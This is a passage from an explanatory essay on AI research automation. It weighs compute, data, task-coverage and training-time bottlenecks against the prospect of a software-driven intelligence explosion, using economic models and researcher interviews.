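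The first version of the analysis uses labour and raw compute as inputs and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. The second version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by the compute that goes into the company's own training runs. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

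The results differ because compute got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. If the price of compute halves and the largest training run grows tenfold, an experiment at 1% of that run's scale costs five times as much as before. Over the decade, companies shifted spending from wages to compute. If the input that matters is raw compute, they shifted towards it when it got cheaper, as they would if it could replace staff. If it is frontier experiments, they spent more on them even though the price rose, which suggests that staff couldn't replace them.

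The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression. This helps the regression explain 98% of the variation, so the close fit is only weak evidence that the regression is right.

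The first estimate has problems too. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 makes compute and labour complements rather than substitutes. The difference would matter mainly late in an acceleration, because with equal weights, a σ of 0.89 still allows 1,000 times the labour to produce 16 times the output, with a ceiling of about 325 times. The second estimate stays close to zero or below it in every check.

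The staff figures also include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive, which seems fair.

### Can researchers make do with smaller or better experiments?

The most detailed reply to the objection is Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson. It concludes that there is a good chance compute won't slow a software-driven intelligence explosion until its late stages, though some of its arguments are much better than others.

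Better software would reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company could run more experiments as well as more AI researchers. If doubling software quality doubles both numbers, research output also doubles, whatever the value of σ, and the condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1.

Better algorithms let researchers run more experiments with the same compute, as long as they can keep learning from models of a fixed capability. If they have to experiment near the frontier, the number of experiments stays the same, because the company will use those algorithms to build a more capable frontier model.

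Davidson replies that this number has already fallen. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is a good argument against a σ near zero, but a weaker one against milder versions of the objection, because the number of researchers was growing rapidly at the same time. Larger training runs may also account for some of the measured progress, since algorithms such as the transformer save more compute at larger scales.

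**Extrapolating from small runs.** A company might not need near-frontier experiments if small ones can predict what will work at scale. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give this some support, since the transformer's advantage visibly grew with scale even in very small models. But the researchers already knew which design to test. A company looking for the next transformer would have to pick it out from many candidates that look about equally good in small runs.

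Some methods can't be tested on small models. One researcher interviewed by Forethought suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, might not improve GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-4. Research on such methods needs a capable model to start from, but not necessarily a complete training run for every test.

Better experiments, with fewer bugs and better-chosen tests, could bring large gains, but these would mostly add to the initial jump. Once a company no longer wastes compute on bugs, it can't gain more by removing them.

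**Better researchers.** Economists estimate the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses aren't strong evidence, but the argument is reasonable, and a model that only counts workers leaves out these improvements. The argument doesn't show that talent could keep making up for experiments that couldn't be run as the AIs moved far beyond the best humans.

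Critics at Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 for σ in US manufacturing, which would cap the speed-up at about fivefold. Davidson points out that such estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two. As with the Jones model, nobody has tested the function over several orders of magnitude, as automated research would require. He is right, but the same objection makes the optimistic rows of the table as doubtful as the pessimistic ones.

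Estimates over longer periods also tend to find a higher σ. One explanation, from Charles Jones, is that businesses need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise research in days or weeks. They could rewrite code and reassign work that quickly, but they would still need experiments to find out whether their new methods gave reliable results.

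His most extreme example is that, with unlimited labour, AIs could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. He admits this isn't practical. It also wouldn't help a company with a fixed stock of chips, because the AIs' thinking would use the same chips, and running the experiment directly would take far less computation.

Published estimates for other industries imply a ceiling of between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, even with trillions of superintelligent researchers, and doubts any ceiling below 30. This is more a judgement about where the ceiling lies than independent evidence, though conversations with AI researchers informed it.

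**Other routes.** The acceleration could continue if even one way of improving AI is not held back by the shortage. Companies might get far with better scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent, or with more fine-tuning, which uses relatively little compute. But some of these routes may soon stop producing gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that needs two processes, each accounting for half its cost. If AI researchers make one of them free, the system becomes only twice as efficient.

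Overall, Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that its exact value within this range matters little in the early stages. It seems, from the table, to matter sooner than he implies. With 1,000 times the labour, research output rises 10-fold if σ is 0.83 and 32-fold if it is 1. He puts the chance of a software-driven explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10–40%. By this he means at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware.

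This is lower than the 49% of simulations in which Tadepalli finds an explosion, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Tadepalli defines an explosion differently and deliberately leaves shortages of experiment and training compute out of his model, so his figure is best read as the odds of an explosion if neither shortage occurs.

### What five AI researchers expected

In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered a version of this scenario for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). They imagined that fast AI copies of every employee had taken over their company's work, multiplying research labour by 900, as in Davidson and Houlden's definition of automated AI research. In the scenario, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the company had additional chips to run the copies.

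Most of them named the time and compute that experiments take as the main constraint. Their estimates of the speed-up varied widely:

| Researcher | A past project of their own | AI progress overall | If no experiment had bugs | If experiments were as small as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | 3 years' progress in 2; 10 in 4–5; 30 in 10 | 30% faster | 5% faster |
| 2 | 2–10 times | 5 years' progress in 1.5 | 1.5–2 times | More than from fixing bugs |
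| 3 | 8–11 times, perhaps far more | 60 years' progress in 3 | 2–5 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' progress in 0.3; 10 in 3–4 | 2–5 times | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' progress in 1; 10 in 1–2 | 5% faster | 15–20% faster |

The last two columns refer only to the experimental part of a project. Forethought summarises the overall estimates as 2 to 20 times the normal pace.

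The researchers also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. Researcher 4 expected progress to be ten times as fast at first, but only about three times as fast over a decade's worth of progress. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the average pace to rise over longer periods. This disagreement is arguably more important than the range from 2 to 20, because it is about whether the pace would jump once or keep accelerating.

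These answers suggest a tighter bottleneck than Davidson expects. With equal weights, his range for σ implies that 900 times the labour would make research 10 to 30 times as fast, and only Researcher 3's answer was clearly within that range of speed-ups. A twofold speed-up corresponds to a σ of about 0.5, and a 20-fold speed-up to about 0.93.

However, the researchers may have been allowing for the inefficiency of a larger workforce rather than a shortage of compute. If 900 times as many workers often duplicate one another's work, the speed-up could be about 5.5 even with a σ of 1 (√900 = 30, and √30 ≈ 5.5). One researcher warned that people in a larger organisation can create more work for one another, such as reviewing each other's code.

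Five people, all from the interviewers' professional networks, can't settle this question. They were also imagining copies of their colleagues, so their answers are weak evidence about researchers much better than any human. The scenario also assumed growing compute and free chips for the copies. With a fixed stock of chips, the same people would presumably have given lower numbers.

### How companies divide their compute

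The best-known evidence that experiments matter is Epoch AI's estimate that they used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Epoch AI compared the company's reported total compute costs with the estimated cost of training the models it released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The 90% includes smaller "derisking" runs, which test a recipe before the company commits to it.

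Whitfill and Wu's assumption looks very different, with only one unit of research compute for every three of training compute. The difference may just be one of definition, since "training" could include models that the company trained but never released. The size of the ratio wouldn't affect their estimates of σ if it stayed constant, but a change over time would.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, show the same pattern as OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) draws on documents from their stock market listings and finds that both spend much more on experiments than on final runs. The rest of their compute goes to generating synthetic data and training models that are never released. Both companies trail the leaders and can learn from the leaders' published ideas, so developers that copy an idea apparently still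 need to work out how to make it work.

If a large share of spending goes to experiments, companies find them valuable, but labour might still be able to replace them. Companies might spend heavily on chips because chips are a cheap substitute for scarce researchers. A better test would be how companies divide their research compute as AI labour becomes plentiful. A growing share should go to running AI researchers if labour and experiments are substitutes, while most should stay with experiments if they are complements.

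An early sign of the first pattern comes from a July 2026 statement by OpenAI, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI didn't give the current share in that statement, and a rise from 0.05% to 5% would still leave 95% of the compute for other uses. The forecast for AI 2027 assumes something closer to the second pattern, with 35% of a leading company's compute going to experiments and only 5–10% to running its AIs.

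Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could learn more by asking their research managers how much more progress a team would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be a rough measure, but they would come from people who trade off researchers against compute every week, and asking would be much cheaper than running a randomised trial.

On current evidence, a large initial speed-up seems more likely than one that lasts through many doublings of software quality. Even with a σ of 0.83, a thousandfold increase in labour would speed up research about tenfold. Lasting acceleration would require something more, most plausibly that small experiments stay informative as the frontier advances.

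### When AI can make its own data

Even with better algorithms, AI developers could also run short of training data. It is hard to judge how much this limit matters, partly because AI companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on data. Cunningham and colleagues report two opposing views. Beren Millidge claims that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, which would make data a natural bottleneck. *Algorithmic progress in language models* instead suggests that most new methods help models learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage is less likely.

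Filtering pretraining text probably gives only a one-time gain. But data for the later stages of training should be easier to produce in quantity, and AI systems can help produce it.

Generating training data with AI works best where a computer can check the result, because reinforcement learning then needs no human-written solutions. A computer can check mathematical proofs written in Lean and measure how fast code runs, so AI systems can generate their own training data for at least part of AI research.

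The method needs some successes to learn from. A training run on the Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra never solved, for example, would have had nothing to reinforce. A developer can start with easier problems and work upwards, but every attempt uses compute, so a shortage of data can turn into a shortage of compute. AI 2027 projects that a leading company would use 20% of its compute to generate training data, at least twice as much as it would use to run its AI researchers.

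Without an automatic check, a company needs some other way to get training data that is better than the model's usual output. One of the researchers in Forethought's interviews proposed organising many copies of a model into a bureaucracy that does better work than any single copy, then training the next model to imitate the group's output. If copies of the new model form a better bureaucracy, the process can repeat. This depends on the group actually doing better work than a single copy. If all the copies share a mistaken belief, the next model may well learn it too.

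Judgement about large training runs is harder to teach in this way. A computer can measure how well a new model performs, but these runs take so long that each company gets only a few results a year. Small runs provide many more examples, which are useful to the extent that their results predict those of large runs.

Other data has to come from the physical world, and extra thinking can't speed up its collection much. Another of Forethought's interviewees said that a lack of real-world data severely limits fields such as robotics, and that work on protein folding and on controlling fusion reactors also needs such data to confirm its results. This researcher thought the best use of abundant AI labour might be to design laboratories that produce physical results faster.

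A shortage of this kind wouldn't necessarily slow AI research itself. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and only the narrow ones have to improve for AI research to accelerate. AI could improve quickly at algorithms, programming and mathematics while progress was slow in fields where answers are harder to check. Economic growth from AI would also generate more data, which gives companies a reason to sell their systems widely instead of keeping them for research.

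## Would tasks that AI cannot do hold research back?

If AI makes half of a research project ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. A 100-day project would take 55 days: 5 for the automated half and 50 for the rest. Even if the automated half took no time, the other half would still take 50 days, so automating half the project can at most double the pace.

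Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The general formula is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. If 90% of the work gets ten times faster, the work as a whole gets 5.3 times faster, and the overall speed-up can't exceed 10 however fast that 90% becomes. Economists call a similar effect Baumol's effect. When some tasks get much cheaper, the remaining tasks take up a growing share of the total cost. In the 100-day project, the unchanged half goes from 50% of the time to 91%.

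Amdahl's law treats p, the share of the work that AI can do, as fixed, but that share keeps growing. Tasks that AI can't do would probably limit the initial speed-up, but they would prevent lasting acceleration only if their share of the work shrank too slowly.

### Why AI has to get both broader and cheaper

Tadepalli built a model of AI research to work out how fast is fast enough. In his model, research consists of many different tasks. AI can do some of them, and a fixed number of human researchers must do the rest. In the usual economic model, by contrast, enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, which he finds implausible.

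AI progress helps research in two ways. Gains in capability increase the share of tasks that AI can do. Gains in efficiency let the same chips get more done on the tasks AI already does, either by doing them with less compute or by doing them better.

Efficiency can't replace capability because the remaining human tasks put a ceiling on research output, however much AI labour there is:

ceiling = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

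How much the tasks AI cannot do would limit research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here describes how easily extra work on one research task makes up for a lack of work on another. If σ is 0, no task can make up for any other. Automating 90% of tasks can then raise output at most 10-fold, because the researchers who used to cover everything can put only ten times as much effort into the remaining tenth. This is the same limit as in Amdahl's law. At Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, the ceiling with 90% of tasks automated is about 370-fold.

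Making AIs more capable can't replace making them more efficient either. A fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of AI researchers until efficiency improves, and teaching them new tasks just divides the same labour among more tasks. Total output therefore can't exceed the combined labour of the humans and the AIs, while each improvement takes more research than the last.

The table gives research output as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone. The last column shows output if the company had 1,000 times as much AI labour as human labour.

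| Tasks AI can do | Ceiling, σ = 0 | Ceiling, σ = 0.61 | Output with 1,000 times the labour, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 | 210 |
| 99% | 100 | 134,000 | 960 |

When AI can do half of the tasks, the company is already at the ceiling, and more AI labour would barely speed it up. When AI can do 99% of them, the company is far below the ceiling, and only more AI labour can speed it up further.

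The ceiling depends heavily on σ, which nobody has estimated for research tasks. Tadepalli uses 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of automation across the whole economy, and gives a range of 0 to 0.83. At 0.83, the ceiling with 90% of tasks automated is over 700,000-fold. Reaching it would require huge amounts of coding and analysis to make up for very little work on the tasks left to people. That seems unlikely if the human task is deciding what to study.

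### Turning time horizons into a share of tasks

Tadepalli estimated α from METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. Measuring α directly would have been better, but there is no complete public list of AI research tasks. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far it has automated each, but it published only the totals.

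To estimate how research hours are spread across short and long tasks, he also used 96 tasks from METR's test suite that skilled people had completed while being timed. For T above four hours, the share of total working time spent on tasks longer than T falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1.31). Each doubling of the time horizon therefore automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the work people still have to do.

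The rest of the calculation goes like this:

1. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.93 a year.
2. The 46% of this growth that comes from better software is about 0.89.
3. Multiplying by 1.31 gives 1.16, so better software alone reduces the human share of the work by about 69% a year.
4. Research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 in logarithms. Dividing 1.16 by (1 − 0.61) × 0.86 gives capability returns of about 3.45.

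These returns are similar to r. A value of 3.45 means that each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the ceiling about 11-fold, and a twofold rise would be enough for acceleration to last. The efficiency returns, at 1.07, are much closer to the threshold of 1. That figure is the natural logarithm of Tadepalli's 2.5-fold annual efficiency gain (0.92) divided by 0.86.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible inputs. The capability returns were above 1 in 85% of them, the efficiency returns in 56%, and both in 49%. He says the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, which is too noisy to support a precise probability.

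Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. If the model is right, a limit on how many AI researchers a company's chips can support is more likely to prevent lasting acceleration than the tasks those researchers can't do. Efficiency also accounts for much more of the uncertainty. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

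### Are longer tasks harder?

The reassuring result for capability depends on few long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli fitted the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour, the exponent fell from 1.31 to 0.52, so each doubling of the time horizon would automate only 30% of the remaining human work. The capability returns would then be about 1.4, which is still enough. But if σ were also 0, they would fall to about 0.5, and progress would eventually slow down.

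Even the lower exponent might be too high, because the data leave out the longest work, which makes it look as though AI will soon run out of harder tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it estimated would take eight hours or more, and nothing in the sample resembles a research project lasting several months. Tadepalli's highest exponent, 1.87, comes from a METR study that asked software developers to contribute jobs of two hours or less.

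METR also designed its tasks to test AI systems, not to represent how researchers spend their time. Including more ten-hour tasks and fewer five-hour ones would have lowered the exponent without any change in AI research itself.

A more basic problem is that a short task can be very hard. A researcher might need only ten minutes to choose which of two experiments should get a month on a large cluster of chips, but the choice could draw on ten years of experience. Under Tadepalli's assumption, AI became able to make that choice as soon as its time horizon passed ten minutes.

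METR's tasks are also unusually tidy. Computers can score them automatically, their scope is clear, and they require little outside context. METR rates each task on 16 kinds of "messiness" that might complicate real work. The average task has 3.2 of them, and none has more than eight. Time horizons are therefore better evidence about AI's progress on tidy work than on the messy parts of research.

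Tadepalli estimates that knowing the exponent exactly would resolve only 2% of the uncertainty about an explosion. But this applies only if task length is a good measure of difficulty. If AI learns messy tasks much more slowly than tidy ones of the same length, the human share of research could shrink too slowly for an explosion, even if time horizons keep growing fast.

### The last human tasks

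The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has made one of the most detailed arguments that humans will keep doing some of this work for years. In his essay *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he agrees that AI is already improving AI, but he expects the gains to shrink as companies add more compute and agents, so that progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

Lambert doubts that AI can soon take over some tasks, including choosing what to work on. He expects AI to automate most engineering and then much of basic model research, including the choice of a model's architecture and training settings. But he doubts that it will find the next big change of approach, comparable to the arrival of reasoning models.

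Judging results is another task that could hold research back. An AI agent can steadily improve a model's score on one test, but a higher score doesn't always make the model more useful. Lambert argues that the best researchers combine many ideas and track many measures at once. He thinks over 90% of the difficulty in post-training (the stages after a model learns to predict text) is getting the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at other things.

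Lambert's *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 response to AI 2027 published on Interconnects, gives an example from his own work. While training the Tülu 3 model, his team found that a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved its mathematics and reasoning. Lambert considers this a lucky find that no one could have reached by optimising a score. However, an automated system could find similar effects by trying many datasets and measuring every skill after each one. The example is therefore better evidence that good judgement reduces the number of experiments needed than that AI research is impossible without it.

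Coordinating large projects may be the hardest task to scale. Lambert says a researcher who uses three or four agents gets a lot more done, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. He expects AI managers to have the same problem. Copies of similar models also tend to suggest similar ideas, so the thousandth copy may add very little.

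People would also still control the budget. Lambert doubts that a company would hand billions of dollars' worth of compute to AI systems doing research, although he considers this a fairly minor friction. A supporter of the fast-takeoff view replied in the comments on Interconnects that if AI researchers were making rapid progress, their improvements would save more compute than their research used. This answers the financial objection well, but a company might still keep people in charge for safety.

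Lambert also cites the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that further progress gets harder as scientists understand more about intelligence. This is a reason to expect diminishing returns, but r already measures that effect. Starting from a low estimate of r and then lowering it further because of the complexity brake would count the effect twice.

### When only a few people have good judgement

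If Lambert is right about judgement, Tadepalli's ceiling could be too high, because the formula assumes that every human researcher can move to whatever work is left. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and AI takes over everything except deciding which large experiments to run. In the model, all 1,000 would then make those decisions.

Lambert expects the final limits to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time that experiments take. If only ten of the 1,000 researchers have the necessary intuition, and they already spend half their time on decisions that need it, the company can at most double the good judgement it uses. With a σ of 0, research would go only twice as fast, no matter how many AI researchers the company ran.

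This example is deliberately extreme. AI could help the ten people decide faster, for instance by preparing evidence and ruling out obviously bad options, and it could run small-scale tests of ideas they would otherwise judge by intuition. But the example shows why the share of working time that AI has automated can be misleading. A task that takes up 1% of a company's working hours could hold back the other 99% if hardly anyone can do it well.

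### Can AI learn research judgement?

A reader on Interconnects asked whether the friction Lambert describes was permanent or "just today's bottleneck". Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, makes a good case in *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that the friction is temporary.

Greenblatt argues that AI companies can train models on the skills that research requires. A model could practise by training small AI systems on eight H100 chips, earning a reward whenever its changes improved them. AI research is in some ways easier to learn this way than mathematics. A mathematician often can't tell whether an unfinished proof is close to working, whereas a researcher trying to make training twice as fast can see when they are halfway there. Improvements in AI also tend to add up, so a model can be useful without making a breakthrough.

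Greenblatt doesn't think deep insight is the main thing AI lacks. Many important ideas in AI are simple once someone has had them. For example, scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, data and compute, take very little time to explain. AI researchers instead need a feel for which experiments will work and how to set them up. He thinks AI is improving at this and can already match mediocre human researchers, but adds that mediocre researchers aren't very helpful.

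His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objects that new ways of thinking are harder to reward than better scores. AI has found impressive proofs and counterexamples in mathematics, but no new theory as important as group theory. Discovering scaling laws meant deciding to study how size and data should grow together, and much of the benefit came later, from larger models. A company training AI to make such discoveries would have to wait much longer and use more compute for each result.

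Greenblatt replies that AI is making progress from small mathematical ideas towards larger ones, and that most AI research depends less on deep theory anyway. He expects skills learned on small experiments to transfer fairly well to real research. How well they transfer is probably the most important unknown here, because companies do too few large runs to train AI on them directly.

People who supply training data could be another bottleneck. AI companies pay human experts to demonstrate difficult work, but these demonstrations may stop helping once AI is better than the experts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

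### Compute can make up for poor judgement

Patel also asked why AI progress hadn't been faster if intelligence helps so much. Many researchers were trying to make models reason in 2022, but the methods worked only once far more compute was available. Greenblatt said that those researchers would have gone faster if they could have run every experiment immediately and without bugs, and that plenty of compute lets researchers succeed even when their settings aren't quite right.

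This suggests compute and research judgement can partly replace each other. A company with plenty of chips can test 100 ideas and keep the best, so it relies less on predicting which ideas will work than a company with few chips does. Judgement would therefore matter most in a software-driven intelligence explosion, where progress comes from better software rather than more chips.

Lambert's exchange with the commenter in 2025 ended on much the same point. The commenter noted that AI 2027 doesn't predict an explosion from automated coding alone. In that scenario, AI that can do all the engineering makes research about five times as fast. From there, people without AI help would need about five more years to build AI that matches the best human researchers, and that AI would raise the speed-up to about 25-fold. The commenter guessed that automated engineering would make research only about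 three times as fast. By Amdahl's law, if engineering took no time, everything else would make up a fifth of the work for a fivefold speed-up, or a third for a threefold one.

Lambert answered that large increases in research speed come from compute rather than ability, and that even the fivefold figure was too high. If he is right, automating research judgement wouldn't help much either. But the commenter could reasonably ask whether brilliant researchers working 100 times as fast would make so little difference.

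Evidence from late 2026 partly supports Lambert. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The need for human judgement evidently hadn't prevented a substantial speed-up. However, the finding covers only "well-specified tasks", which Lambert already expected AI to get much better at.

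AI could also surpass the best human researchers in judgement. In Tadepalli's model, choosing research directions better only makes that task more efficient, and he acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. The model also assumes people will always have to do some share of the work, however small. It is therefore most useful for the period when AI is taking over research, and much less useful once no tasks are left for people.

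## How short can the time between AI generations become?

Training a frontier AI model takes about three months today. Automated researchers might cut this to a few weeks, but probably not to hours. A minimum training time would keep AI capability from becoming infinite by a finite date, but progress could still keep accelerating, with years of progress happening in a few months.

Researchers must design, train, test and deploy a new AI system before it can help build the next one. The time this takes is the generation time. The equation behind r, the returns to research effort, leaves out this delay and treats every improvement as helping with research as soon as someone finds it.

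The training run currently takes up only a small part of the time between AI generations. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, puts the gap between frontier models at one to two years. Suppose a company spends nine months designing a model and three months training it. If AIs do the design work ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 months to about four, and training takes up more than three-quarters of it. The company can start designing the next model during the training run, but without help from the model being trained.

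### When can growth become infinite?

Many models of AI progress use a continuous-time equation such as dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the capability of AI and k is a constant. If p is 1, A grows exponentially. If p is above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls singular growth. The Jones equation also gives singular growth after full automation if r is above 1. The date is best read as a point by which some other limit must have slowed growth.

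Singular growth is much harder to get when improvement comes in rounds. Call the length of the nth round Tₙ and the gain in capability from it ΔAₙ. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite by a finite date if and only if:

**ΣTₙ converges and ΣΔAₙ diverges to +∞**

Capability passes every level within a finite time if and only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time and their gains add up to more than any fixed amount. If only finitely many rounds fit, and each adds a finite amount, capability is still finite at the end.

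In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, described a case that meets both conditions. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals, and Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the work that kept it doubling. Each doubling would make the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next would take half as long. If the first took two years, the second would take one year, the third six months, and so on. All the doublings together would take four years.

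Now suppose every round takes six months, but the gains grow quickly. Each round adds the square of current capability, so a system with a capability of 6 gains 36. The table compares the two cases, both starting from a capability of 1.

| Rounds completed | Shrinking rounds: years elapsed | Computing speed | Six-month rounds: years elapsed | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
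| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 8 | 1.5 | 42 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 16 | 2 | 1,806 |
| 5 | 3.875 | 32 | 2.5 | 3.3 million |
| 10 | 3.996 | 1,024 | 5 | A 209-digit number |

If AI improves in six-month rounds, its capability eventually outgrows any exponential but remains finite on every date. If the same rule applied continuously, capability would become infinite after six months, whereas with rounds it would only have doubled by then.

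The rounds also have to shrink fast enough for their total time to be finite. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who later refined Solomonoff's model, found that growth would be singular if machine speed rose with the square of the generation number, but not if it rose only in proportion to that number. If the first round takes two years, all the rounds in the quadratic case finish within about 3.3 years. In the linear case, the rounds take two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on. They never all finish, although the machines would complete about 12,000 of them in 20 years.

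Ord's theorem is about whether growth becomes infinite, which can be a poor guide to how fast it is. If the first round took two years and each later round was 1% shorter than the one before, growth would become infinite, but only after 200 years.

### What would a minimum generation time rule out?

Any minimum time between generations, even a minute, rules out singular growth in Ord's model. But Ord stresses that growth could still be dangerously fast. If AI made progress ten times as fast as human researchers would, with no further acceleration, it would make a decade of progress every year.

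Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly have several phases. Progress would accelerate while generations got shorter, then grow exponentially at a much faster rate than before once they reached their minimum length, and finally level off as AI approached some limit on its capability. Suppose each generation is three times as good as the last. With one generation a year, AI improves threefold a year. With one every three months, it improves 81-fold a year, which would take four years at the old pace. With one a month, it makes a year's worth of progress at the old pace every month, which would count as an intelligence explosion on the definition Chan and colleagues use.

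This depends on each generation bringing the same proportional gain. If improvements get harder to find, a short generation may not allow enough research to triple capability again. Diminishing returns could therefore slow progress on top of any minimum generation time.

Generation time is different from the time software takes to double in quality. The doubling time can fall towards zero while the generation time stays the same, as in the six-month example. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, software eventually doubles in quality about every two weeks. That is possible with three-month generations, but each generation would have to be about 90 times as good as the last.

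An estimate of r above 1 is also weaker evidence of an explosion than it seems, because whether growth is singular depends on how the process behaves over its whole course, and researchers can measure only a small part of that. Ord still counts high measured returns as some evidence for an explosion, but he also wants to know how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

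### How long does a training run have to be?

So far, training runs have been getting longer. In July 2025, Epoch AI looked at 38 leading language models released since 2020 and found that training time had grown about 40% a year. Longer runs let developers use more compute without buying more chips, and they account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

Epoch AI expected this trend to end around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029, because a very long run commits the developer to ageing chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve g-fold a year, the useful compute from a run of L years is proportional to L × g^(−L), which is highest when L = 1/ln(g). Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware at the same price improves 1.35-fold, so g is about 4 and the best run length is 8.6 months.

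The same formula suggests that training runs would get shorter if software progress sped up. If algorithms improved ten times as fast and chips stopped improving, the best length would be just over a month. A developer planning a longer run would do better to wait for improved algorithms before starting. The formula has no lower limit, though, so it can't show how short a run could be in practice.

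With a fixed number of chips, a shorter training run also uses less compute, so developers would have to give up some capability for speed. Forethought's median assumption is that software has to double in quality about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, developers must also halve the length of the training run, which they can do by using one more doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model with half the compute. Doubling the pace then takes six doublings instead of five, so Forethought estimates that the acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

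That estimate assumes that training runs shorten gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also made a simple model of a more sudden change. In it, software is already doubling about every month when AI takes over all AI research, but training still takes 100 days. Half the compute goes to finding better algorithms and the other half to further training. The table shows how many months pass before progress becomes infinite in the model.

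| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 100 days | First run takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The last row also assumes that software starts out doubling about every two weeks. In the other rows, retraining makes the explosion two to three times as long, and every explosion with retraining takes at least ten months. A company that had shortened its training runs before full automation would lose much less time than one that automated its research unexpectedly.

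These results are probably too optimistic about the later stages. Forethought assumes that training can keep getting faster, and its simple model updates the AI continuously, so the model has no minimum generation time. If a useful training run could never take less than, say, a week, and each new AI brought the same proportional gain, growth would become exponential at that point, though still fast. Going from 100 days to a week takes fewer than four halvings, so a minimum of that length could matter quite early.

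### Can developers improve a model without retraining it?

Companies can avoid long training runs by improving a model they already have. They can fine-tune it, give it better tools, rewrite its scaffolding or make it cheaper to run, and some of these changes take effect within minutes.

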